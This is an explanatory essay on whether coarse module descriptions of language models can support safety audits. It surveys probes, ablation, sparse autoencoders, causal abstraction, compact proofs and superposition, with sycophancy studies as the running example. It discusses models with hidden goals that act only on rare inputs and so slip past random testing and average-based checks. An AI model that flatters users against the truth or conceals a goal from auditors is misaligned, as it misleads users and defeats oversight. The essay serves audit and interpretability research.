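# Whether coarse-grained module descriptions can answer safety-relevant questions about AI models

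## What safety audits ask and the units in which a model can be described

A safety audit of an AI model is a search, by its developer or by outsiders, for harmful behaviour that ordinary use might not reveal. Auditors can question the model and observe its behaviour. If they have access to its internals, they can also study the computation behind that behaviour, using methods from a field called interpretability. Researchers in that field sometimes describe a single unit among millions, and sometimes divide the model into a handful of large parts and describe what each does. A description by large parts is short enough for a person to hold in mind. Researchers disagree about whether it preserves the signs auditors most need, which are signs that a model is deceiving its users or has a hidden goal (an undisclosed aim that guides its behaviour).

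### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate results are called activations, and they vary with the input.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that researchers often experiment on, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, each of which computes a single number.

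The residual stream connects the layers. It holds one long vector for each token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), which every layer reads and adds to. If $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what the layer computes, then, ignoring input from other tokens, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. Because the vector is a running sum, any later layer can read what any earlier layer added. The design therefore doesn't isolate any part of the computation from the rest, and if a model has separate parts, they must have come from training.

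### From neurons to the whole model

The neuron is the smallest unit in common use. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. One feature normally involves many neurons. A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or features, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. A module is a group of parts that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the model, and that together do an identifiable job. The largest unit is the whole model, described only by its inputs and outputs.

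Unlike a circuit, a module has to be mostly self-contained. Researchers identify a circuit by its contribution to one behaviour, and the same attention heads can contribute to many other behaviours.

### Probes, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, records the activation vector $x$ that each produces at some layer, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$ is near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent ($\sigma$ maps any number into that range). The fitted probe can then score any new input with very little computation. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes on every attention head of two models to detect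 sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user at the expense of the truth. The signal was concentrated in a few heads in the middle layers. A high score means that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular part of its network. The researcher switches the part off, or replaces its output with an average or with the output from a different input (the last is called patching), then runs the model again and looks for a change. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, switched off 13 of the 208 attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model's rate of agreement with users' false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging plain factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Those heads evidently hold agreement back, and the model can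 judge facts without them. An ablation that changes nothing doesn't rule out that the model uses the part. In models with 70 billion weights, replacing the output of the corresponding heads with an average no longer showed that the model needed them, which Pandey attributes to other parts doing the same work.

Both methods require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, relaxes this requirement. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It first computes the strength of each feature, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$, where each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first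 term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given input. People then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strong. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a single-layer transformer, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used it to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The software developer Simon Willison, quoting from the results, highlighted one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. The names are human guesses, and the features do not describe whatever the reconstruction misses.

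### One behaviour at three grains

Sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because its user believes something else, can be described at the level of the whole model as a rate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a user's opinion to multiple-choice questions and counted how often models adopted it. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%, and half of the questions were ones that the model had first got wrong and the suggestion would have corrected. A second set of prompts was therefore enough to show that some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy is stubbornness.

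At the grain of the circuit, the description becomes a sequence of steps. An earlier account, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), worked by layers and placed the shift towards the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that something happens before that. One of their questions has the answer helium, and the user states a belief in the option that reads hydrogen. The researchers ran the model with and without the opinion, patched the last token's vector from the opinion-free run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how far the original answer came back:

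$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's preference for the original answer over the changed one, "plain" is the run without the opinion, and "target" is the run that receives the patch. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In Llama-3.1-8B the value began to rise around layer 12. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options and stated no opinion, so that the model's answer changed for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. The value then stayed near zero until layer 17. The opinion thus enters several layers before the model retrieves any answer, and it biases the retrieval. Probes on the early heads involved could decode the user's answer but little about the correct one. Ablating a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy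 and left accuracy on plain questions nearly intact, although the opinion was spread over more heads in the other two models examined.

Neurons and features are finer units still. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models, trained a probe on the resulting features to tell sycophantic responses from others, and translated the probe's largest weights back into neurons. They then retrained only the neurons identified this way, about 3% of the total. In the smaller model, sycophantic choices fell from about 90% to 50%, the level of guessing between two responses, on questions about language research and philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. Although a list of neurons is finer than a circuit, it explains less here because it shows where to edit the model but not how an opinion turns into an answer.

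### Module descriptions and coarse readouts

Chen and colleagues found that an early group of heads registers the user's opinion and a later group retrieves an answer under its influence. This summary has the form of a coarse-grained module description, which describes a model as a small number of modules, their jobs and the signals between them, without the detail inside each. A commenter on Thane Ruthenis's forum post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022) explained the idea using graphs. If we draw the network's computation as points joined by lines, sort the points into groups and merge each group into a single point, we get a quotient graph, which shows only the groups and the connections between them. The two groups of heads have not been shown to be modules in the strict sense, because the experiments did not test whether they interact only weakly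 with the rest of the model.

A coarse readout is a summary signal taken from a model's activations, such as a probe score or a short text. A good readout is not evidence that the model divides into modules. For example, a probe for sycophancy could work well on a model with no modules, because it needs only one usable direction in the residual stream, and hundreds of attention heads may have contributed to that direction.

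A readout only has to give the right score, whereas a module description has to be faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts what the model does, even after someone has altered one of the parts. This requirement is much stricter, but a faithful description supports predictions about interventions, which a score alone does not.

### Five kinds of audit question

How much any of this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The questions fall into five kinds.

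1. *Is something happening now?* The auditor has one answer or one action to judge and wants to know, say, whether it is deceptive. A reliable score would do.

2. *What is it?* An auditor who already suspects a hidden goal needs to learn which goal. Broad labels can fail here. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. The outputs were so alike that a classifier working from the text alone sorted them with 57.8% accuracy, but from layer 14 onward the activations separated perfectly. A single score for "sycophancy" would merge the three.

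3. *Why did it happen?* This is the question after an incident, and it asks for a cause: something that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Such answers don't always require a look inside. Many people suppose that models defer in order to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader, and never the user, would see the answer, and the user's false belief moved them about as much as before.

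4. *Can it be removed or changed?* The auditor wants the behaviour gone and everything else left alone. In two open models Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that best supported sycophancy, about one in ten million. Sycophancy fell, and scores on reading, factual recall and coding held up. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to such sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Standard tests of ability would have missed the damage.

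5. *Is it absent everywhere?* This covers all inputs, including those that no tester has thought of, and it is much the hardest to answer. Chen and colleagues' circuit shows one way to get it wrong. When the user names no alternative and merely asks "Are you sure?", only 4 of the 10 most influential early heads are the same as before, and several of the newcomers work by suppressing the correct answer. An auditor who watched only the heads that carry a stated opinion could see little and pass a model that still caves in.

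### The case for looking for large parts

People who hope to answer such questions by studying a model's large parts often start from an analogy with the brain. Neuroscientists have linked language, memory and emotional responses to particular brain regions, often without knowing how these functions work. Like brains, artificial networks learn over time and spread their representations over many units, so perhaps a network trained as a single piece also develops regions with separate roles. Proponents call this emergent modularity, to distinguish it from the modularity of systems that developers deliberately assemble from several networks.

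Safety work would benefit greatly if a model's structure matched its functions. If auditors could find the region responsible for goal-directed planning or deception, even crude monitoring of its activity might be enough, without reading individual thoughts. Developers could also zero out the region's weights and retrain the rest of the model to recover lost abilities. A more speculative proposal is to deliberately train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour settles in a module that developers then remove. Proponents concede that the evidence that structure matches function is mixed.

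Ruthenis argues, without relying on evidence from the brain, that modules imply data formats. If two specialised parts of a network have to cooperate, a message from one must pick out a definite response in the other and mean the same thing each time. If they have a great deal to communicate, the messages must combine reusable pieces according to fixed rules. A researcher who works out a format can then read everything sent in it. Ruthenis expects an advanced model to contain a world model (its store of concepts about how things are), a set of heuristics triggered by particular contexts, and a general-purpose planner. Ruthenis lists seven interfaces among these parts and with the outside world, and decoding the right one would let an auditor "literally read off the AI's plans". Intervening at an interface should also have few side effects, because its only function is communication. Ruthenis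 considers it hopeless to go through a highly capable model feature by feature, because there are too many features.

The *Introduction* to a project begun at the 2022 AI Safety Camp notes that people seem to keep their goals somewhat separate from their picture of the world. It raises the question of whether goals in artificial agents are also often submodules and, if not, whether training could favour agents whose goals are separate and so easier to modify and control.

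One reader of Ruthenis's post, who had spent five years with the source code of the database program MySQL, doubted the premise. A central function in MySQL has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. It works, but twenty years of optimisation have left it with no clear internal boundaries. The reader expected training to have a similar result, with networks reusing whatever is already available. Another commenter replied that the function is a small part of the program and that comments in the code divide it into five phases. That is a fair answer for software, but programmers wrote those comments, and an auditor of a trained network would have to find the phases without them.

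The broader objection is that describing a network by its large parts could leave out the details that distinguish a deceptive answer from an honest one. This could happen because a trained network may spread each computation over many parts that also serve other computations. It may also represent more features than it has dimensions (superposition), so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things (polysemantic neurons).

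## When a coarse description preserves the answer: the theory

Leaving detail out of a description does no harm if the detail can't change the answer. But it is hard to know whether the detail matters without first working it all out.

### Near-decomposability

In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described a class of systems for which coarse descriptions work well. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

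Let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$ for each degree of difference. If all cubicles are the same size, the temperature of cubicle $i$ changes as

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j r_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, no more than some small number $\varepsilon$ for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for the rest. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run it depends on them only through an aggregate, which one can read off the equation. Once every cubicle in room $A$ is at $T_A$ and every cubicle in room $B$ is at $T_B$, the heat passing from $B$ to $A$ is

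$$\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} r_{ij}\,(T_B - T_A) = R_{AB}\,(T_B - T_A)$$

where $R_{AB}$ is a single number for the whole wall. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict the rest of the building's history.

If a neural network were like this, an auditor could study one module alone and replace the others with a few summary numbers. But the result depends on weak links between rooms, enough time for each room to settle, and a question that averages can answer. If one cubicle out of twenty is 20 degrees too hot, the room's average rises by only one degree. That barely affects a forecast of the heating bill, but someone relying on the average to detect a fire could miss it.

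There is no particular reason to expect a language model to meet these conditions. It runs through its layers once for each token, so nothing has time to settle. The links may not be weak either. When Simon applied the idea to an economy, he had to make an exception for consumption, because consumers buy from most industries. The residual stream, which all layers share, looks more like consumption than like a wall in the building. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his work, also calls non-linearity a problem for near-decomposability and says the 1962 account leaves it out. In the building, a link of strength $\varepsilon$ has an effect proportional to $\varepsilon$, but in a network a faint signal can change the whole output if it pushes a sum past a threshold.

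Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were very rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. He also left open the possibility that the world looks hierarchical to us partly because we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Similarly, the behaviours that interpretability researchers manage to explain may be the ones that happen to divide neatly into parts.

### Testing a description by swapping states

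Causal abstraction, a more recent theory, doesn't require weak links and gives an exact test of whether a description is faithful. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the description as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others.

Their worked example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The analysis starts from a high-level model that solves the task in the obvious way. It computes $Y_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $Y_2$, whether the second pair matches, then outputs whether $Y_1 = Y_2$.

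The researcher then specifies an alignment, which assigns non-overlapping groups of neurons to the high-level variables and maps the activations of each group to the values of its variable. Any leftover neurons go into a group that the description ignores. In a small network whose weights Geiger and colleagues set by hand, four neurons in the first hidden layer stand for $Y_1$ and the other four for $Y_2$.

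The test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher patches one group's activations from a run on a "source" input into a run on a different "base" input. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Each has one matching pair, so the answer to each is "false". Taking $Y_1$ from the source gives the high-level model two non-matching pairs, so it predicts "true". The patched network also outputs "true". Running the network on these two inputs without patching would not have tested that prediction.

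The high-level model is an exact abstraction if every such swap comes out as predicted. The hand-built network passes on all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 with two. With larger networks researchers have to sample, and they report the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{network's output under } i = \text{high-level model's output under } \omega(i)\}\big]$$

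Here $i$ is a swap drawn from a distribution $P$, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding swap in the high-level model.

An abstraction can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable into one. In the example, many activation patterns count as "match". Merging them is harmless as long as they have the same effect on the rest of the network. The merged value summarizes the state of a group, as room temperature does in Simon's example, but here the groups can interact with any strength.

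*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that researchers could find no groups of neurons that played the parts of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in a network that learned the task by training. They did find the algorithm using distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation of the space of a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate draws on many neurons. A computation can therefore be spread over shared neurons and still have a faithful description in three variables. This means the objection from distributed computation can't be right in its simplest form. But $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are then directions in a shared space, not modules, and an auditor who wanted to remove one would have no obvious set of neurons to remove. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that a description can agree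 exactly with a network under corresponding interventions without showing where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables also requires an alignment.

### What a flexible map can prove

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes empty if any function, however complicated, can be used to translate activations into variables, rather than just a rotation. Any network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, given mild assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, each layer's activations preserve all information about the input, any output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations, and the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

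Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently complicated map can implement the algorithm itself, almost regardless of the network. The activations identify the input, so the map can recover the input and anything an algorithm might compute from it. Every output is reachable, so the map can also turn each swapped state into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires.

Their experiments support this. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. Using a flexible non-linear map, the researchers matched an algorithm for this task with 100% accuracy to language models that had random weights and had learned nothing. Maps restricted to rotations came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained. This seems like a good reason to prefer rotations, and the researchers share that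 intuition, but they say they can't justify it formally. They conclude that nobody has a principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

One reply is that a good map should work on new cases. Sutter, Minder and colleagues themselves found that accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical object implements almost any program. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this explains much. A child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces because she has learned the three-step method should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, whereas a contrived mapping gives no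 basis for predicting performance on arrows. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would cope with unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

The reply is persuasive, but it gives auditors more work, because they often can't easily produce the new cases they care about.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that the other natural reply, allowing only linear maps, isn't safe either. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible hypothesis is that the model has an internal variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so moving the carry variable from the second run into the first should change 91 to 81. They found no such variable using rotations. They did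 find one using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and swapping its value had the predicted effect.

But the map had joined two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other moved the answer up or down by ten. The map turned a difference along the first into a movement along the second, although the model doesn't appear to connect them. When the researchers removed the whole plane containing both directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, against 99.1% for planes chosen at random, though other parts of the model may have compensated, as with any ablation. In another model, Pythia-1b, the method even found a variable that makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman, a rule that English doesn't have and that a competent model has no reason to learn.

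Checking where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention can catch some of these cases. For a genuine feature, they already lie in the region of the space that produces their outputs. In the carry example, they all lay in a neutral region, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Auditors will need checks like this because someone looking for a "deception variable" can probably find one direction that separates deceptive prompts from honest ones and another that makes answers more deceptive. A map that combines the two directions could pass the swap test even if the model itself never connects them.

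### Typical behaviour and absence

Even with the right map, accuracy under swaps is an average, and an average can leave out the only case that matters. Take a network with ten yes/no inputs, which does something dangerous when all ten are on and is harmless otherwise:

$$f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{10}, \qquad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Suppose someone describes the network as never doing anything dangerous, $g(x) = 0$. On inputs drawn uniformly at random, this description agrees with the network in 1,023 of 1,024 cases, or 99.9% of the time, and the remaining cases are those where the network behaves dangerously.

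A thousand random tests miss that one case with probability

$$\left(\frac{1023}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38$$

Random testing makes no sense for this network, because trying all 1,024 input combinations is certain to find the dangerous one. With thirty inputs, there are about a billion combinations. A million random tests then have less than one chance in a thousand of finding the dangerous one, and a 95% chance takes about 3.2 billion tests. Real prompts have far more possibilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts just ten tokens long.

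Examining a network's internals doesn't automatically make the danger easier to find. Suppose the ten-input network has two modules, one detecting whether the first five inputs are all on and the other detecting the same for the last five, and the network acts only if both conditions are met. If an auditor replaces the first module's state on one random input (the base) with its state on another (the source), the danger appears only when the source has its first five inputs on and the base has its last five on, which again happens one time in 1,024.

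Knowing what each module does helps. Each module outputs yes on one input in 32, so a hundred random inputs will show any given module's yes with probability 0.96. The auditor can then combine a yes from each module in a single run and observe the result. For thirty inputs split into two halves, about 100,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a given module's yes, compared with the 3.2 billion needed to find the behaviour itself by random sampling. "Never dangerous" and "two detectors and a final step that needs both" are both coarse descriptions, but the second answers the question. The auditor has to know, however, that the second description is complete. If the network had another, equally rare route to the same behaviour, the two-module description could match the network on every sampled swap and still omit that route.

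The underlying difference is between two kinds of claim. Writing $d$ for the size of a disagreement, a claim about typical behaviour and a claim about absence are, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[d(f(x), g(x))\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x\, d(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

Geiger and colleagues' general definition of an approximate abstraction leaves open which statistic to use to summarize the errors. They note that Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed the maximum, but interchange intervention accuracy uses the mean. If there are $N$ equally likely inputs and the abstraction is either right or wrong on each, a mean error of $\varepsilon$ allows $\varepsilon N$ wrong cases, so it rules out all errors only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/N$.

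The mean is enough for many purposes. If a model passes a thousand random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which may be all a developer needs to know about sycophancy in everyday use. But this result is very little evidence against a hidden goal. A model with such a goal might act on it only in circumstances that testers rarely create, and the test distribution $P$ could give those circumstances no weight.

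### Simplified models outside their training conditions

Experiments can partly show how badly a coarse description fails on unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this by turning simplified descriptions of models into working models. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with twenty kinds of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict which bracket closes next, which requires finding the most recent one still open. After training, they were almost perfect on bracket patterns they had never seen and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

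The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, which does the finding. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most, a standard first step in interpreting a model. With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns, but it diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original still did well. A researcher relying on the simplification would have underestimated what the original model could do in new conditions, which is a serious mistake if the ability is harmful.

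Another simplification, which made the layer attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention, erred the other way. It matched the original model on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The team also found gaps between original and simplified versions of larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps were bigger for predictions that depend on an exact rule, such as matching brackets, than for those where many local clues suggest the same answer.

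*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a follow-up, suggests one reason why this happens. A small network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two strongest directions of its internal representation, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. The strength of a signal is thus a poor guide to its importance. Anyone who simplifies a model by keeping its strongest signals might lose the complicated behaviour that an audit is meant to examine, and the familiar test results would not reveal the loss.

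### What a proof costs

A proof can cover every input without running each one, and a good description should in principle make the proof short. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much understanding a short proof requires. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all work in much the same way. They attend mostly to the largest number (each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4) and copy whatever they attend to.

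That sentence is a good coarse description. To turn it into a guarantee, the researchers had to deal with everything it leaves out. Where an ordinary ablation puts typical values in place of the unexplained parts, a proof must assume the worst values that those parts could take. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, which used the description to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

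| Proof strategy | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Also use the account of what each path does | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof treats as unknown. Separating the paths cuts the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Going further cuts the computation by another factor of sixteen but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the drop comes entirely from what the description leaves unspecified. Some other strategies of similar length guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million.

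*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later presented compact proofs as a test for causal explanations obtained by any method, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. This test is stricter than swapping states on a sample, because parts of the network that merely happened to behave well don't count as evidence for the explanation. The paper also lists further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

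Even so, these guarantees concern average accuracy. The four-number task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 mistakes. The method allows other measures of performance, so one could in principle try to prove that a particular output never occurs. The obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the small leftovers in each component that look like noise and that nobody can explain. Their effect may be slight in practice, but without knowing how they combine, one has to assume the worst case in the proof, and over many components that assumption soon makes the guarantee useless.

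## Superposition and polysemantic neurons as an objection

The unexplained remainder that weakens these proofs looks like noise. A network that packed many features into few dimensions would leave a similar remainder, and such packing is the usual reason for doubting that a network's large parts have separate jobs. This objection tends to conflate three claims that weaken the case for modules to different degrees: that neurons are polysemantic, that features are in superposition, and that computation is distributed.

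### Three separate claims

Researchers have observed that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the inputs that activate them most are of several unrelated kinds. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. Distributed computation concerns how the network computes results rather than how it represents features. Many parts contribute to one result, and each of them contributes to other results too.

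Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the features are at right angles and there is no superposition. A rotation by 45 degrees separates them completely. Or suppose a network multiplies two numbers by means of the identity

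$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

A network with only two numbers to represent can still have neurons that respond when either number is large. Someone who varies one number at a time might call those neurons polysemantic.

Superposition doesn't require neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses the word "neuron" only where a network's design makes individual axes special, as when a function like ReLU acts on each number separately. Such a design can encourage features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such axes, because rotating it and adjusting the weights to match would produce an identical model. It can still hold overlapping features in superposition.

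Only distributed computation contradicts modularity outright, and only when every result draws on neurons throughout the network that also serve everything else. Such a network can't be divided into modules. A thousand neurons can jointly compute a result without contradicting modularity if they all belong to one module. Polysemantic neurons and superposition matter to an auditor mainly as signs or causes of sharing across the network.

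### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen by training networks small enough for the result to be visible. Each network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers assign to it. Each synthetic feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

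When five features are active most of the time, a network with two dimensions represents only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When they are rarely active, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU represents only the top two, however rare the features are.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Corners that aren't neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. If the columns have length 1, $b = 0$, and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the network outputs 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for each neighbour. The other two features would get −0.81, but the ReLU turns this into zero. A negative $b$ can also remove the false outputs for the neighbours. With columns of length 1.20 and $b = -0.45$, the network recovers any feature that is active alone at full strength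 almost exactly.

The network can give wrong outputs when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their directions largely cancel, and the sum points towards feature 2, which lies between them. With the weights just given, the network outputs 0 for features 1 and 3, which are present, and 0.44 for feature 2, which is absent. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of superposition, has an example in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

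Whether packing features together is worth the interference depends on how often the features are active. If each of five features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the rest, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand. Dropping three of them instead would cause an error whenever any of the three was active, or on about 30 inputs in a thousand. But if each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs, and packing is no longer worthwhile.

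Now treat the two dimensions as two neurons and call each one a module. If feature 1 points along the first neuron, the five directions are:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Four of the five features are in both "modules". Rotating the pentagon doesn't help, because no two corners are 90 degrees apart, so at most one can lie along an axis. Ablating the first neuron deletes feature 1 and slightly weakens features 2 and 5, but it also makes feature 3 look more like feature 2. With columns of length 1 and $b = 0$, an input that contains only feature 3 now produces 0.56 for feature 2 and 0.35 for feature 3.

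### Overlap inside a module and overlap between modules

This example is a little unfair as a test of modular descriptions, since two dimensions have room for only one group of features. Suppose instead that a network has ten features and four neurons, with features 1 to 5 in a pentagon on the first two neurons and features 6 to 10 in a pentagon on the other two. It still has two and a half times as many features as dimensions, and every neuron is polysemantic. But $W_i \cdot W_j = 0$ whenever $i$ and $j$ belong to different pentagons, so activity in one pair of neurons doesn't affect the outputs for the other pair's features. "Two modules, each handling five features" is a faithful description of this network. If a researcher swapped the state of one pair between runs, only the outputs for that pair's five features would change.

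Superposition therefore doesn't make a module description inaccurate if the overlapping features all belong to the same module. The description fails when features from different modules overlap, because the activity of one module's neurons then partly reflects the other module's features, and removing either module's neurons impairs the functions of both.

Elhage and colleagues ran experiments that give some idea of which case to expect. They trained networks on data in which certain features tended to be active together. The networks usually represented these correlated features in orthogonal directions and used overlapping directions for features that were seldom active together. With two groups of correlated features, the directions were nearly orthogonal within each group and overlapped between the groups. When there were too few dimensions for this, correlated features got neighboring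 directions or were merged into a single averaged direction. Features that tended to exclude each other often got opposite directions.

This looks bad for modules organised by topic. Organic chemistry terms tend to appear together, as do terms for poetic metre, but the two groups rarely appear in the same text. Overlapping a chemistry feature with a metre feature therefore does the least harm, and that overlap crosses the boundary a person would draw between modules. Merging features, by contrast, favours coarse descriptions, because a merged direction is already a coarse description of its group. The evidence for all of this comes from synthetic data, though, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks.

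If real networks behave this way, how much it undermines a module description depends on the audit question. Two features that are each active on one in a thousand inputs, independently of each other, are both active on one in a million. A module description that ignored their overlap would be right almost all the time, and a monitor built on it might work well. But someone who has to rule out a behaviour on every input can't ignore these coincidences, because an attacker could produce them on purpose. Elhage and colleagues report preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. The problem is worst for removal, because a developer who deleted the chemistry neurons would damage the model's handling of metre on every poem, even those that didn't mention chemistry.

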